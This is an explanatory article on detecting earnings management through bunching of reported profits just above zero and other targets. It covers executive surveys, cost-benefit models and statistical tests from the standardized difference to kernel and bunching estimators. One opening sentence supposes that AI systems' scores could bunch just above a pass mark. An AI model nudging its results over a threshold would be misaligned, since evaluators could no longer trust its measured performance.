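# Bunching at thresholds as statistical evidence of earnings manipulation

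## Why companies care about landing just above a target

Bunching at a threshold means that more results than expected fall just past a figure people want to reach, and fewer fall just short of it. Researchers look for it in exam marks, race times and clinical trial results, and it could also appear in the scores of AI systems that have to clear a pass mark. Much of the argument about what it proves concerns company accounts. Companies report small profits more often, and small losses less often, than they would if results were spread smoothly. The accounting researcher Carla Hayn first pointed out this irregularity at zero in 1995. The surplus just past the threshold is called a pile-up, and the shortage just short of it is called a gap. Together they form a discontinuity, which accountants also call a kink.

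One explanation is that managers nudge small losses into small profits. Understanding how and why they would do this requires some basic accounting.

### Earnings, cash and one estimate

A company's earnings differ from the cash it took in minus the cash it paid out. Accountants count a sale when the company delivers the goods, whether or not the customer has paid. Suppose a furniture workshop delivers $500,000 worth of tables in a year and spends $492,000, all in cash, on wood, wages and rent. By the end of December, its customers have paid $400,000 and still owe $100,000. The workshop has paid out $92,000 more than it has received, but its accounts show a profit of $8,000, before one further item.

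That item is the allowance for unpaid bills. Some customers will never pay, and the owner has to estimate how much of the $100,000 to treat as lost. At 10% the allowance is $10,000 and the workshop reports a loss of $2,000. At 7% the allowance is $7,000 and it reports a profit of $1,000. Nobody can know in December which estimate will turn out right, and an auditor might well accept either.

The year's accruals are the difference between earnings and cash flow. The workshop's accruals are what customers owe less what the owner expects to lose, which comes to $90,000 under the more pessimistic estimate and $93,000 under the more optimistic one. Much of a company's accruals depends on estimates like these. Accruals also tend to reverse. If customers do fail to pay $10,000, the workshop has to book the missing $3,000 as a cost next year, so choosing 7% moved $3,000 of profit from next year into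 this one.

### Accounting choices, business decisions and fraud

Earnings management is when managers make choices, within or outside the accounting rules, to move reported earnings towards a desired figure. Picking 7% because it yields a profit is earnings management within the rules. American companies report under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which leave room for judgement about bad debts, the value of inventory and pension liabilities, among other things.

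The owner could instead leave the estimate alone and change how the business operates. Putting off servicing the saws saves $3,000 this year. A discount in December brings forward sales that would have come in January. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found signs that companies that narrowly avoided an annual loss had cut prices, spent less on items such as research, and overproduced. Overproduction raises this year's profit because a factory's fixed costs are spread over every unit it makes, and the share assigned to unsold units is recorded as inventory instead of as an expense.

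An owner who invoices a customer for tables that nobody ordered has broken the rules and committed fraud, whatever the sum. Fraud is harder to distinguish from judgement with estimates, because an owner who honestly expects to lose 7% and one who expects 10% but writes 7% produce identical accounts. The owners differ only in what they believed, which outsiders cannot observe. Outsiders also cannot observe unmanaged earnings, the figure that the company would have reported if nobody had aimed at a target.

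### The three usual thresholds

*Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) sets out the three targets that most later research has used: zero, earnings for the same period a year earlier, and the consensus forecast of the analysts who follow the company's shares. Listed companies usually express these as earnings per share, which is earnings divided by the number of shares.

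Degeorge and his co-authors gave two reasons why a cent matters more at these points than elsewhere. The first is psychological. People treat positive and negative numbers as different in kind, and they judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The second is that thresholds save effort. A bank may lend only to companies that report a profit, because that is easier than adjusting the interest rate to each company's performance. A board can tell shareholders in a few words that earnings have risen six years running, while a record of five increases and one 1% fall is harder to present favorably.

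Executives may manage earnings to reach a threshold even if only some of the people who judge the company care about it. Degeorge and his co-authors imagined an executive who faces a small loss and doesn't know whether the board cares about thresholds. There is a 25% chance that it does, and a board that does would dismiss the executive with a probability of 40%. The overall risk of dismissal is then 10%, which may be enough to make the executive manage earnings to avoid reporting the loss. A minority of boards that care about thresholds can therefore cause a disproportionate amount of earnings management.

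### What finance chiefs told researchers

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives why companies care about meeting earnings targets. They e-mailed a questionnaire to 3,174 executives and left paper copies at a conference in New York in November 2003. About one in ten of those they approached replied, representing 401 companies, and they based most of their analysis on the 312 they could identify as public. They also interviewed 20 executives at length.

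Of the respondents whose companies had analysts following them, 85.1% agreed that the same quarter of last year was an important benchmark, 73.5% named the analysts' forecast and 65.2% named reporting a profit. By contrast, Degeorge and colleagues examined quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1996 and concluded that zero was the predominant threshold. The two results could both be right, because the companies in the survey were larger and more profitable than the average listed company, and the earnings of such companies are seldom close to zero.

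When executives were asked why they tried to meet benchmarks, 86.3% said it built credibility with the capital market, 82.2% said it supported the share price, and 77.4% said it helped the management team's reputation. Only 40.1% mentioned employees' bonuses, and 26.5% mentioned the risk of breaching loan terms. Much of the fear was about what investors would infer from a near miss. Investors believe a sound company can always find another cent or two, so they conclude that a company that falls a cent short has already used up its reserves. One finance chief compared a missed target to a cockroach, because people who see one assume there are hundreds behind the walls.

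Graham and colleagues then asked what a company might do, within GAAP, if it looked likely to miss its target as the end of a quarter approached. Of the respondents, 79.9% agreed that it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% that it might delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value. Support for accounting choices was much lower. Only 27.9% agreed that it might draw on reserves set aside earlier, and 7.9% that it might alter accounting assumptions, a category that includes the workshop's allowance.

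Those last figures are hard to take at face value because the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom were recent, and American executives had just begun to certify their accounts personally under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Managers may really have switched from adjusting their accounts to changing business decisions, which one of them said an auditor cannot readily challenge. They may also have found it easier to admit to cutting advertising than to adjusting an accounting estimate to meet a target.

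A later survey got around some of this reticence by asking about other companies. For *Earnings Quality* (2013), Dichev, Graham and colleagues wrote to about 10,300 addresses in late 2011 and received 558 replies, 169 of them from finance chiefs of public companies. They asked what percentage of companies use discretion within GAAP in any given year to report earnings that misrepresent the business. The public-company finance chiefs gave an average answer of 18.4%. They estimated that when such a company reports earnings of $1 a share, an average of 9.85 cents is misrepresented. Finance chiefs of private companies gave higher figures, 30.4% and 12.35 cents.

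These figures are the impressions of the roughly one in twenty who answered, and they varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points around the 18.4%. Taken literally, they imply that about a fifth of companies shift about a tenth of their earnings, or some 2% of earnings across the economy, which is far less than estimates from statistical models of accruals. The respondents also thought that only about 59% of these companies were pushing earnings up, and that the rest were pushing them down, perhaps often to save some profit for a weaker year.

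In the earlier survey, 40.1% of executives agreed that bonuses explained their own company's behaviour, while 88.6% in the later one agreed that executive pay drives misrepresentation at companies in general. An obvious explanation is that executives are more candid about other companies than about their own, but the surveys were also eight years apart and worded their questions differently. In the later survey, 92.9% also agreed that outside pressure to hit benchmarks was a motive, and 93.5% agreed that the wish to influence the share price was.

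One finance chief told Dichev and colleagues about a small adjustment that raised earnings by a cent a share. The company had been setting money aside for a share scheme that would pay out only if managers met three-year targets. When the targets began to look out of reach, the finance chief reversed the accrual. The finance chief considered the decision proper, and said an outsider would probably never have known about it because the amount was included in general expenses.

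### Costs, benefits and a maximum move

These motives fit into a simple model, which Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) describe in words in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities*. Reaching the threshold brings a fixed benefit in the form of better terms from lenders and suppliers, a higher share price and a safer job. The drawbacks of manipulation grow with the amount by which managers have to raise earnings because, as Degeorge and colleagues explained, managers use the methods with the fewest drawbacks first. Raising earnings to the threshold is therefore worthwhile only within some maximum distance below it.

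Suppose that reaching the threshold brings a benefit of 4 and that moving earnings by an amount *m* costs *m*², in the same units. A company whose unmanaged earnings fall 1 short of the threshold will move them up to it, because the cost is 1 and the benefit is 4. A company that falls 1.5 short will do the same, at a cost of 2.25. At a shortfall of 2, the cost equals the benefit, so the company gains nothing by moving. At a shortfall of 3, the cost would be 9, so the company reports its loss. No company has a reason to go beyond the threshold, since the benefit stays at 4 while the cost keeps rising.

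The example has 800 companies, 100 in each interval from 4 below the threshold to 4 above it. The right-hand column shows a milder case, in which only one company in four is able and willing to manage its earnings.

| Earnings relative to the threshold | Unmanaged | All eligible companies move | One in four moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| −3 to −2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| −2 to −1 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
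| −1 to 0 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 200 companies that start within 2 of the threshold move to the other side, leaving a gap where they started and a pile-up where they land. Real histograms look more like the right-hand column but are even blurrier, because the maximum move differs from company to company. If the benefit falls from 4 to 1, the maximum move shrinks from 2 to 1. Burgstahler and Chuk expect it to be larger, in dollars, for big companies, which have more transactions to adjust and whose auditors overlook larger sums as immaterial. They expect it to be smaller for companies in financial trouble, which have less room to adjust their earnings and less to gain from a small reported profit. These differences matter a good deal when researchers test for a discontinuity.

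In the model, borrowing earnings from the future also lowers the following year's earnings. Degeorge and colleagues found that companies that looked likely to have boosted their earnings just across a threshold did worse afterwards than a control group.

One item in the 2003 questionnaire comes close to testing the model directly. Executives had to imagine a worthwhile project, returning 16% a year at a company whose capital cost 12%, that would take ten cents off this quarter's earnings per share. Analysts were expecting $1.90. On average, respondents put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the project would lower earnings from $2.00 to $1.90, but at 59% if it would lower them from $1.90 to $1.80. The project and its cost were the same in both cases, and a fixed reward for reaching the threshold would produce such a drop.

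A third case fits the model less well. A company already heading for $1.40 will miss the forecast whatever it does, so under the model it should be as willing to take the project as the company at $2.00. Respondents put the chance at about 52%, which surprised the researchers. A likely reason is that investors punish a large shortfall more than a small one, so every extra cent has some value and the cent that reaches the threshold has more. If the reward were 2 for each unit of extra earnings, with no bonus at the threshold and the same cost of *m*², every company would do best to move up by exactly 1. The whole distribution would shift to the right without changing shape, so a histogram would show no gap or pile-up even though every company was managing its earnings.

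## How a pile-up is measured

To measure a pile-up, researchers choose a threshold, adjust earnings for company size, and sort the companies into intervals by adjusted earnings. Then they estimate how many companies each interval would hold if nobody had aimed at the threshold, and test whether the actual count differs from the estimate by more than chance would explain.

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, provided the model for this procedure. In the accounts of American companies from 1976 to 1994, they found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. They also found unusually few small decreases in earnings from one year to the next and unusually many small increases. Degiannakis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An alternative approach to detect earnings management to meet or beat benchmarks*, describe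 the many studies that have since copied, amended or criticized Burgstahler and Dichev's method.

### From raw earnings to a histogram

Researchers have to choose the threshold before they look at the data. In a histogram of sixty bars, about three will look abnormal at the conventional 5% level by chance, and anyone who looks for the oddest bar can invent a reason why managers would care about it. Burgstahler and Dichev tested two thresholds, zero earnings and the previous year's earnings. For the second, they plotted the change in earnings, so the threshold was again zero. They also found that many of the few records showing earnings of exactly zero were database errors, and later researchers usually delete those records.

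The next step is to scale earnings by company size, because a loss of $200,000 is close to breaking even for a company worth $100 million but severe for one worth $1 million. Burgstahler and Dichev divided each company's earnings by the market value of its shares at the start of the year, which turns the two losses into −0.2% and −20%. Other studies divide by total assets. Without some adjustment for size, an interval of fixed dollar width would be too wide for the smallest companies and too narrow for the largest, though some critics argue that the division distorts the histogram.

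Interval width is harder to choose. Burgstahler and Chuk argue that it should roughly match the most a typical company will move its earnings. In the model with 800 companies, one in four will move up by as much as 2 to reach the threshold, so intervals 2 wide hold 150 companies just below the threshold and 250 just above it. Intervals 4 wide hold 350 and 450. The contrast is much weaker because the wider intervals include many more companies that were too far below to move or had no need to. Narrow intervals cause a different problem. If they are 1 wide, the gap covers two intervals with 75 companies in each, so the one just below the threshold holds no fewer companies than the one below it.

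Burgstahler and Dichev used widths of 0.5% of market value for earnings and 0.25% for changes in earnings. Burgstahler and Chuk justify these widths on the grounds that auditors often let pass errors of up to about 5% of expected earnings. If a company's shares are worth 10 to 20 times its yearly earnings, 5% of earnings is between 0.25% and 0.5% of market value. The match is reassuring, although Burgstahler was defending widths he had helped choose 18 years earlier. Degiannakis and colleagues found that other researchers have used widths from 0.25% to 1% for earnings, and most of them chose a width by eye or by a statistical rule of thumb.

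### The standardized difference

Burgstahler and Dichev estimated the expected count in an interval in about the simplest way possible, by averaging the counts in the intervals on either side. They then divided the difference between the actual and expected counts by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance from one sample to the next. Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024), in *Kinked accounting?*, give the formula in shares of the sample. In counts it becomes:

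standardized difference = (*n* − ½*k*) ÷ √[*Np*(1 − *p*) + ¼*Nq*(1 − *q*)]

*N* is the sample size, *n* is the count in the interval and *k* is the combined count in the two neighbouring intervals. The shares *p* and *q* are *n*/*N* and *k*/*N*. Under the square root, the first term is the sampling variance of the interval's own count and the second is the sampling variance of the neighbours' average count.

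In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 company-years (each one company's result for one year), four neighbouring intervals contain 180, 120, 260 and 240 results, with zero between the second and third. The interval just below zero contains 120 results, 100 fewer than its two neighbours' average of 220. Dividing that difference by its standard error, √(118.6 + 105.2) or about 15.0, gives a standardized difference of −6.7. The interval just above zero contains 260 results, 80 more than its neighbours' average of 180. The standard error there is √(253.2 + 86.8), or about 18.4, so the standardized difference is +4.3.

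If nobody managed earnings and the counts near zero followed a straight line, the statistic would fall outside ±1.96 by chance in about one sample in twenty, and would practically never reach −6.7. Burgstahler and Dichev's real earnings data gave equally extreme statistics of −8.00 just below zero and +5.88 just above, which Lahr (2014) quotes in *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation*.

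Lahr also points out that their formula leaves out a term. A company that falls in one interval cannot fall in the next, so the counts are slightly correlated, and the variance should include a further *Npq*. In the example, this adds 5.3 to a variance of 223.7 and changes the test statistic from −6.7 to −6.6. The omission hardly matters when each interval holds only a few percent of the sample. The formula also treats every company-year as an independent draw, which may matter more because the same company appears in many years.

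A significant statistic shows that the histogram has a break, and Burgstahler and Dichev looked for further signs that managers had caused it. They found evidence that companies increased their earnings through two components, cash flow from operations and changes in working capital. Working capital is roughly inventory and customers' unpaid bills minus what the company owes in the short term. The breaks were also weaker among companies with a poor record of recent profits, as the cost-benefit model predicts.

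The evidence on which components of earnings companies adjust has proved harder to reproduce than the histogram. Santana and Sarquis (2021), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, repeated the whole design on 426,697 company-years from 116 countries between 1996 and 2017, scaling by total assets. Profits of up to 0.5% of assets far outnumbered losses of up to 0.5%. Companies that started the year with larger current assets and liabilities, and so had more items to adjust, were more likely to report earnings just above zero. But Santana and Sarquis could not tell whether companies had used cash flow, working capital or other accruals to do so, and they found no consistent discontinuity in changes in earnings.

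### Distorted neighbours

The standardized difference is simple but flawed, because it estimates the expected count in each interval from neighbouring intervals that may also be distorted. If companies have moved from just below zero to just above it, the pile-up above zero raises the expected count just below, and the gap below zero lowers the expected count just above.

Suppose that without earnings management the counts would have risen in a straight line, from 180 to 200, 220 and 240. The table compares the estimate from neighbours with these counts.

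| | Just below zero | Just above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Actual count | 120 | 260 |
| Expected from the neighbours | 220 | 180 |
| Difference | −100 | +80 |
| Expected from the smooth slope | 200 | 220 |
| Difference | −80 | +40 |

Measured against the slope, the gap is 80 and the pile-up only 40. Comparing each interval with the average of its neighbours exaggerates both, because it adds half of the pile-up to the gap and half of the gap to the pile-up. The pile-up is exaggerated more because the gap is larger. The interval just above zero therefore looks 44% too full, when the true excess is 18%.

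So at most 40 of the 80 missing small losses can have become the smallest profits. The two outer intervals hold exactly as many companies as the slope predicts, so the other 40 must have moved beyond them in either direction or dropped out of the sample. Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, found the same imbalance in real accounts. They measured the gap and the pile-up year by year for American companies, and the gap was generally larger in percentage terms. They concluded that the missing small losses do not simply turn into small profits.

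A researcher who trusted the straight-line assumption could correct for the leakage. The test measures the gap plus half the pile-up on one side of the threshold, and the pile-up plus half the gap on the other, so two equations recover the 80 and the 40. But the correction assumes that earnings management has affected only those two intervals. Companies that can shift their earnings by more than one interval will also have left a gap in the next interval down.

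### Large samples and awkward peaks

The standardized difference also conflates the size of a discontinuity with the size of the sample. If the example had only 1,000 company-years in the same proportions, the four intervals would hold 18, 12, 26 and 24. The statistics would be −2.1 and +1.4, and the pile-up would no longer be significant. With 100,000 company-years they would be −21.1 and +13.7. The same proportion of small losses is missing in all three samples, but larger samples measure it more precisely, so the statistic grows with the square root of the sample size.

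This makes the statistic a poor guide for comparing years or countries. Chardonnens and colleagues calculated it for companies with sales above $2 million and also directly estimated the share of small losses that were missing. In 1987, 57% of the expected losses in the interval just below zero were missing and the statistic was −4.19. In 1997, only 39% were missing, yet the statistic was slightly stronger at −4.49, partly because the sample was 44% larger. Widening the intervals also strengthens the statistic, because each interval then holds far more companies. When the researchers tripled the width from 0.5% to 1.5% of market value, the missing share in 1997 fell to 33% but the statistic strengthened to −10.18.

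Some researchers avoid the problem by dividing the number of companies just above zero by the number just below. In the four-interval example the ratio is 260 to 120, or about 2.2, and it does not grow with the sample size. But most companies make a profit, so counts normally rise as earnings pass through zero, and the smooth slope alone gives a ratio of 1.1. Researchers therefore need to estimate the ratio expected without a discontinuity before treating a ratio above 1 as evidence of bunching.

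If the distribution of earnings naturally peaks at the threshold, the test can show a pile-up even when nobody manages earnings, however large the sample. Suppose that 10,000 company-years of unmanaged earnings peak just above zero, with 180 and 240 in the last two intervals below it and 300, 240 and 180 in the first three above. The neighbours of the tallest bar average 240, so it stands 60 above its expected count. The standardized difference is +3.0, which is statistically significant but results only from the natural peak. If the counts rose more and more steeply towards the peak, the interval just below zero would also appear too empty.

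The smallest quarter of the companies in Burgstahler and Chuk's sample had a median market value of $7.5 million. Many companies this small earn close to nothing, and the tallest bar in their histogram stood immediately above zero. Its test statistic was significant, but Burgstahler and Chuk classed the evidence as inconclusive because the true peak of unmanaged earnings might lie there anyway. They added that the bar was so much taller than both its neighbours that no plausible natural distribution seemed likely to produce it. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what natural distributions look like, which the test was meant to make unnecessary. The test is much more reliable for the larger companies, whose peak lay well to the right of zero.

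### Fitting a smooth curve

A kernel density estimate draws on many more companies than the two neighbouring intervals hold. The researcher places a small hump over each company's earnings and adds the humps together to get a continuous curve. The height of the curve at a point *x* is

(1/*Nh*) × Σ *K*((*x* − *X*ᵢ)/*h*)

where *X*ᵢ is the earnings of company *i*, *K* is the shape of the hump and *h*, the bandwidth, sets how wide it is. Humps from the crowded side of zero spill over onto the empty side, so the curve runs smoothly across the threshold. The researcher can then compare the number of companies in any interval with the area under the curve there.

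Chardonnens and colleagues express the result as a percentage of the expected count, which doesn't grow just because the sample is larger. For all companies in 1997, the interval just below zero held 36% fewer firms than the curve predicted, and the one just above held 40% more. With intervals three times as wide, the shortfall was 28% and the excess was 13%. The excess shrank much more than the shortfall, so the extra firms reporting profits were very close to zero, while the missing losses came from a wider range.

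The result now depends on the bandwidth, as it did on the interval width before. With very narrow humps, the curve follows the data down into the gap and up into the pile-up, so neither stands out. Very wide humps flatten every real feature of the distribution, including peaks unrelated to manipulation, so the test finds discontinuities too easily. Most researchers rely on a rule of thumb that suits data with a bell-shaped distribution. Lahr showed that for earnings the rule gave a curve plainly inconsistent with the data, and starting from such a curve biases the test towards finding a discontinuity. Chardonnens and colleagues use a bandwidth of this kind. They say the pattern over time is almost the same with other versions of the estimator, which supports their comparisons between years more than it supports the exact percentages.

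Lahr chooses the bandwidth from the data. He starts with the rule of thumb and finds the point where the running total of companies, counted from the largest loss upwards, differs most from the running total under the curve. He then draws 2,000 new samples from the real one, each of the same size and with repeats allowed, to see how much the running total at that point varies by chance. If the curve's total lies outside this range, he narrows the humps, and if it lies inside, he widens them. He ends with the smoothest curve whose total stays inside the range, and tests the counts on either side of the point against it.

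The procedure can also locate a discontinuity when the researcher hasn't specified where to test for one. In 175,349 American company-years from 1976 to 2010, the largest departure from smoothness came at earnings of 0.006% of market value, 16 observations above zero. It is hard to think of a smooth natural distribution that would produce the largest departure at that point.

For the part of his sample most like Burgstahler and Dichev's, Lahr obtained statistics of −7.10 and +6.26. Their neighbour method gave −10.24 and +7.57 on the same data at nearly the same width. The discontinuity at zero is still significant under the stricter test, but the original method made the evidence look stronger than it was.

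Lahr is more skeptical about counting the companies responsible. As a sample grows, his curve can follow the data more closely, so the measured gap shrinks even if the underlying distribution stays the same. He concludes that nobody can work out how many companies managed their earnings without further assumptions about what unmanaged earnings look like. He says the same of Burgstahler and Dichev's method, where the answer depends on the interval width and the assumption of a straight line. Any estimate of the share of small losses managed away therefore depends on such assumptions.

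### Two methods from economics

Economists outside accounting have faced the same measurement problem, and in 2008 Justin McCrary published a test for cases in which people can manipulate the figure that decides how others treat them. The test estimates the height of the distribution at the threshold twice, once from the observations below and once from those above, and checks whether the two heights differ. Because each estimate uses observations from only one side, the gap below the threshold does not affect the upper estimate, and the pile-up above it does not affect the lower one. The test assumes only that the unmanaged distribution has no jump at the threshold. The slope may change there, so in principle a pointed peak at zero would not produce a false positive. In practice the test averages over a band of observations on each side, and a steep enough peak inside that band can still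 look like a jump.

De la Rosa and Niebuhr (2019), in *Loss aversion and the zero-earnings discontinuity*, applied the test to quarterly earnings scaled by total assets, using 189,598 announcements by listed American companies between 1985 and 2018. The test statistic was 45.2, but much of that reflects the size of the sample. The difference in height is more informative. It was 0.68 on a logarithmic scale, which means the distribution was about twice as high just above zero as just below it.

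McCrary's test measures the jump but not how many companies are missing or where they went. To estimate both, de la Rosa and Niebuhr used the bunching estimator, which economists developed to study taxpayers who keep their income at the edge of a tax bracket. The researcher removes the part of the histogram around the threshold, fits a flexible curve to the rest, and uses the curve to predict the counts in the removed part. Because the distorted intervals are left out of the fit, they cannot bias the expected counts.

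De la Rosa and Niebuhr sorted earnings from −7.5% to +10% of assets into intervals 0.1% wide and fitted an eleventh-degree polynomial. Between −1% and −0.1% they found 2,579 fewer announcements than the curve predicted, a shortfall of a little over a quarter. Between zero and 1% they found 2,202 more than predicted. They suggest that some companies with small losses raise their reported earnings above this range, while others accept a bigger loss now to report better earnings later. They cite a second, smaller pile-up at around 2% of assets as support, though it is only weakly significant.

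De la Rosa and Niebuhr report standard errors that correspond to roughly 130 announcements for the gap and 265 for the pile-up. If the errors are independent, the difference of 377 between the gap and the pile-up is only about 1.3 times its own standard error, so it could easily be zero. The two figures also come from separate fits. To measure the gap, they raised the curve above zero to make room for the missing losses, thereby assuming that those companies moved up. To measure the pile-up, they reversed the constraint.

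The estimator works only if earnings management stays within the range the researcher excludes. If some companies move their earnings further than that, the researcher fits the polynomial to managed earnings as if they were normal. The researcher also chooses the polynomial's degree, though de la Rosa and Niebuhr got similar results with every degree from 7 to 15. Their standard errors reflect how badly the polynomial fits the histogram, but not the error that would result if a polynomial were the wrong kind of curve for bridging the threshold. Researchers can't determine whether it is from data on reported earnings.

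### A test without intervals

Degiannakis and colleagues tried to eliminate the need for an interval width. They discard extreme values, rank the remaining companies from lowest to highest earnings, and plot each company's earnings against its rank. The curve is steep where companies are scarce and flatter where they crowd together, so a gap followed by a pile-up appears as a steep rise and then a flat stretch. A polynomial fitted to the whole curve smooths out this pattern and shows what the sequence of earnings would look like without a discontinuity.

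They then compare the real and smoothed earnings with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in the other and does not assume a bell-shaped distribution. If there is a discontinuity, the two series should match over the whole sample but differ around the threshold. In American data from 2000 to 2020, they find discontinuities at zero in both earnings and changes in earnings, whether or not they scale the figures by company size.

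Degiannakis and colleagues tested whether the method would find a discontinuity in any data by running it again after subtracting discretionary accruals, the part of accruals that a statistical model cannot explain by a company's business. The discontinuities disappeared, which they take as a sign that managers' accounting choices had created them. But the models estimate discretionary accruals with considerable error. Random error in the subtracted amounts moves companies across zero in both directions, which would blur a discontinuity whatever its cause.

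## Ordinary causes of a discontinuity at zero

A discontinuity at zero could arise even if no manager cared about the threshold. Researchers might create it when they divide earnings by market value or leave out companies with incomplete records. Taxes, write-offs and ordinary business decisions could also produce it, because they affect profits and losses differently.

Durtschi and Easton (2005) started much of this argument in *Earnings Management?*. They found a clear discontinuity in earnings divided by share price, but none in net income measured in dollars or in earnings per share. They thought scaling, sample selection and differences between profitable and loss-making companies were much more likely causes than earnings management, and concluded that the shape of a histogram is not by itself evidence of earnings management.

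### Dividing by market value

Dividing earnings by market value changes how far from zero a company appears, though a loss remains a loss. If companies with small profits have higher share prices than companies with small losses, the division puts the profits closer to zero than the losses. Durtschi and Easton found this difference in share prices at the start of the year.

Suppose nobody manages earnings and 100 companies report each possible amount of profit or loss per share, in whole cents. Shares in the loss-making companies cost $2, and shares in the profitable ones cost $4. A researcher divides earnings per share by the share price and sorts the results into intervals of 0.5%.

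| | Losses | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Companies per cent of earnings | 100 | 100 |
| Share price | $2 | $4 |
| 0.5% of the share price | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Companies within 0.5% of zero | 100 | 200 |

The histogram of unscaled earnings is flat, but the histogram of earnings scaled by share price has twice as many companies just above zero as just below it. More generally, if the unscaled distribution is smooth at zero, the scaled distribution jumps there by a factor equal to the average share price of companies just above zero divided by that of companies just below.

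However, earnings management could also produce a difference in average prices. Suppose that 100 companies with $1 shares make a small profit and another 100 make a small loss. Among companies with $10 shares, some managers have turned small losses into small profits, so 15 report a small profit and only 5 a small loss. The average share price is $2.17 for companies with small profits and $1.43 for those with small losses. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to compare companies with similar share prices.

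Burgstahler and Chuk split American company-years from 1990 to 2009 into four equal groups by share price. In each group, they compared the share prices of companies that had lost one cent a share with those of companies that had earned one cent. The prices differed significantly only in the cheapest group, where shares cost up to $2.50, and within that group only among shares below $1.

The price difference that Durtschi and Easton noticed is real, but it can explain less than 2% of the discontinuity. When Burgstahler and Chuk scaled all the companies' earnings by market value, the interval just above zero held 762 more company-years than the one just below. Companies with shares below $1 accounted for 13 of the 762.

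### Small and large companies in one histogram

Burgstahler and Chuk attributed the disappearance of the discontinuity when Durtschi and Easton measured earnings in dollars to the width of the intervals. Durtschi and Easton had sorted companies of every size into $100,000 intervals and had looked only at earnings between −$5 million and $7 million. Intervals of that size are far too wide for a company worth $7.5 million and far too narrow for one worth $2 billion, so they could hide a discontinuity among both small and large companies.

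Burgstahler and Chuk repeated the analysis separately for four equal groups of companies, sorted by market value. They first used the $100,000 intervals and then intervals with widths roughly proportional to company size.

| Group | Median market value | $100,000 as a share of it | Discontinuity with $100,000 intervals | Adjusted width | Discontinuity with adjusted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
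| Smallest | $7.5 million | 1.33% | Inconclusive | $20,000 | Inconclusive |
| Second | $50.1 million | 0.20% | Significant | $100,000 | Significant |
| Third | $235.2 million | 0.04% | Not significant | $500,000 | Significant |
| Largest | $1,983.1 million | 0.005% | Not significant | $2.5 million | Significant |

The second group is the strongest evidence against the scaling explanation, because its unscaled dollar earnings show a discontinuity at the interval width Durtschi and Easton used. In the combined histogram, the smallest companies obscure this discontinuity because their earnings cluster around zero, whereas the median company in the largest group earned $95 million, far outside the range that Durtschi and Easton examined. The results for the smallest companies are inconclusive at either width because their distribution peaks just above zero.

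Burgstahler and Chuk set their interval widths by a simple rule, which makes it less likely that they adjusted them to get the result they wanted. They kept the $100,000 width for the size group it suited and multiplied or divided it by five for each step in size, which gave widths between 0.13% and 0.27% of median market value. A badly chosen width can also hide a real discontinuity much more easily than it can create a false one, except near a peak or on a steeply curving slope.

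Sorting companies by market value could itself create a discontinuity in the upper groups, even if the combined distribution had none. If profitable companies are worth more than loss-making ones with earnings of a similar size, more of the small profits will fall in the upper groups and more of the small losses in the lowest. But the smallest companies would then have too few small profits, whereas in fact the tallest bar in their histogram is the one just above zero. Burgstahler and Chuk also sorted companies by the previous year's sales, which don't depend on the share price, and the discontinuity in the upper three groups was still highly significant.

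Burgstahler and Chuk found much the same with earnings per share. Durtschi and Easton had used one-cent intervals for all companies. Close to zero, the quartile of companies with the lowest share prices supplied about 10 times as many observations as the second quartile, 40 times as many as the third and 80 times as many as the highest. When Burgstahler and Chuk widened the intervals to 2, 4 and 8 cents for the three upper quartiles, discontinuities appeared in all three. The evidence was weakest for the most expensive shares, where the pile-up was significant only at the 10% level.

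Results for the quarter of the sample with the lowest share prices were again inconclusive. Burgstahler and Chuk then divided that quarter at a share price of $1 and found a discontinuity above that price but none below. About 20% of the company-years below $1 had no revenue, and about 35% had negative book value, meaning that recorded debts exceeded recorded assets. The absence of a discontinuity among these troubled companies fits the cost-benefit model. It would be stronger evidence if Burgstahler and Chuk had predicted the $1 dividing line before looking at the results.

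Durtschi and Easton showed that the discontinuity disappears under a different method, but this does not establish that the original method created it. Burgstahler and Chuk compare that inference to repeating an experiment with a much smaller sample, failing to get a significant result, and concluding that the first result was false. Burgstahler and Chuk have the stronger argument on scaling. Degiannakis and colleagues also rejected scaling as the cause, using a test that does not require an interval width.

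### Companies missing from the sample

A researcher who divides earnings by market value at the start of the year has to drop every company without a share price for that date. Burgstahler and Chuk's database had no such price for 35,962 company-years, or about one in five. Durtschi and Easton found that this requirement removed a larger proportion of losses than of profits, and that the discontinuity weakened when they put the missing companies back. They saw a similar problem in studies that cover only companies followed by analysts. If analysts are less likely to follow loss-making companies, those studies will include too few losses.

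Burgstahler and Chuk replied with an example. Suppose that 75 companies with share prices report a small loss and 175 report a small profit, a ratio of 2.33. Companies without share prices have no discontinuity, with 125 small losses and 125 small profits. The combined sample has 200 small losses and 300 small profits, so the ratio falls to 1.5. Requiring a share price removes 62.5% of the small losses but only 41.7% of the small profits. This matches the pattern Durtschi and Easton found, but the discontinuity among companies with share prices existed before the other companies were removed.

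The same figures therefore fit both explanations. If earnings management causes the discontinuity and companies without share prices do less of it, leaving those companies out will remove more small losses than small profits. They probably do less of it, because they lack one of the most common motives in the survey by Graham and colleagues, which was to support the share price.

The right sample depends on the population of interest. Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2007), in *An alternative interpretation of the discontinuity in earnings distributions*, argued that a study of listed companies should exclude those without prices. Their view has some credibility because they doubted the earnings management explanation for other reasons.

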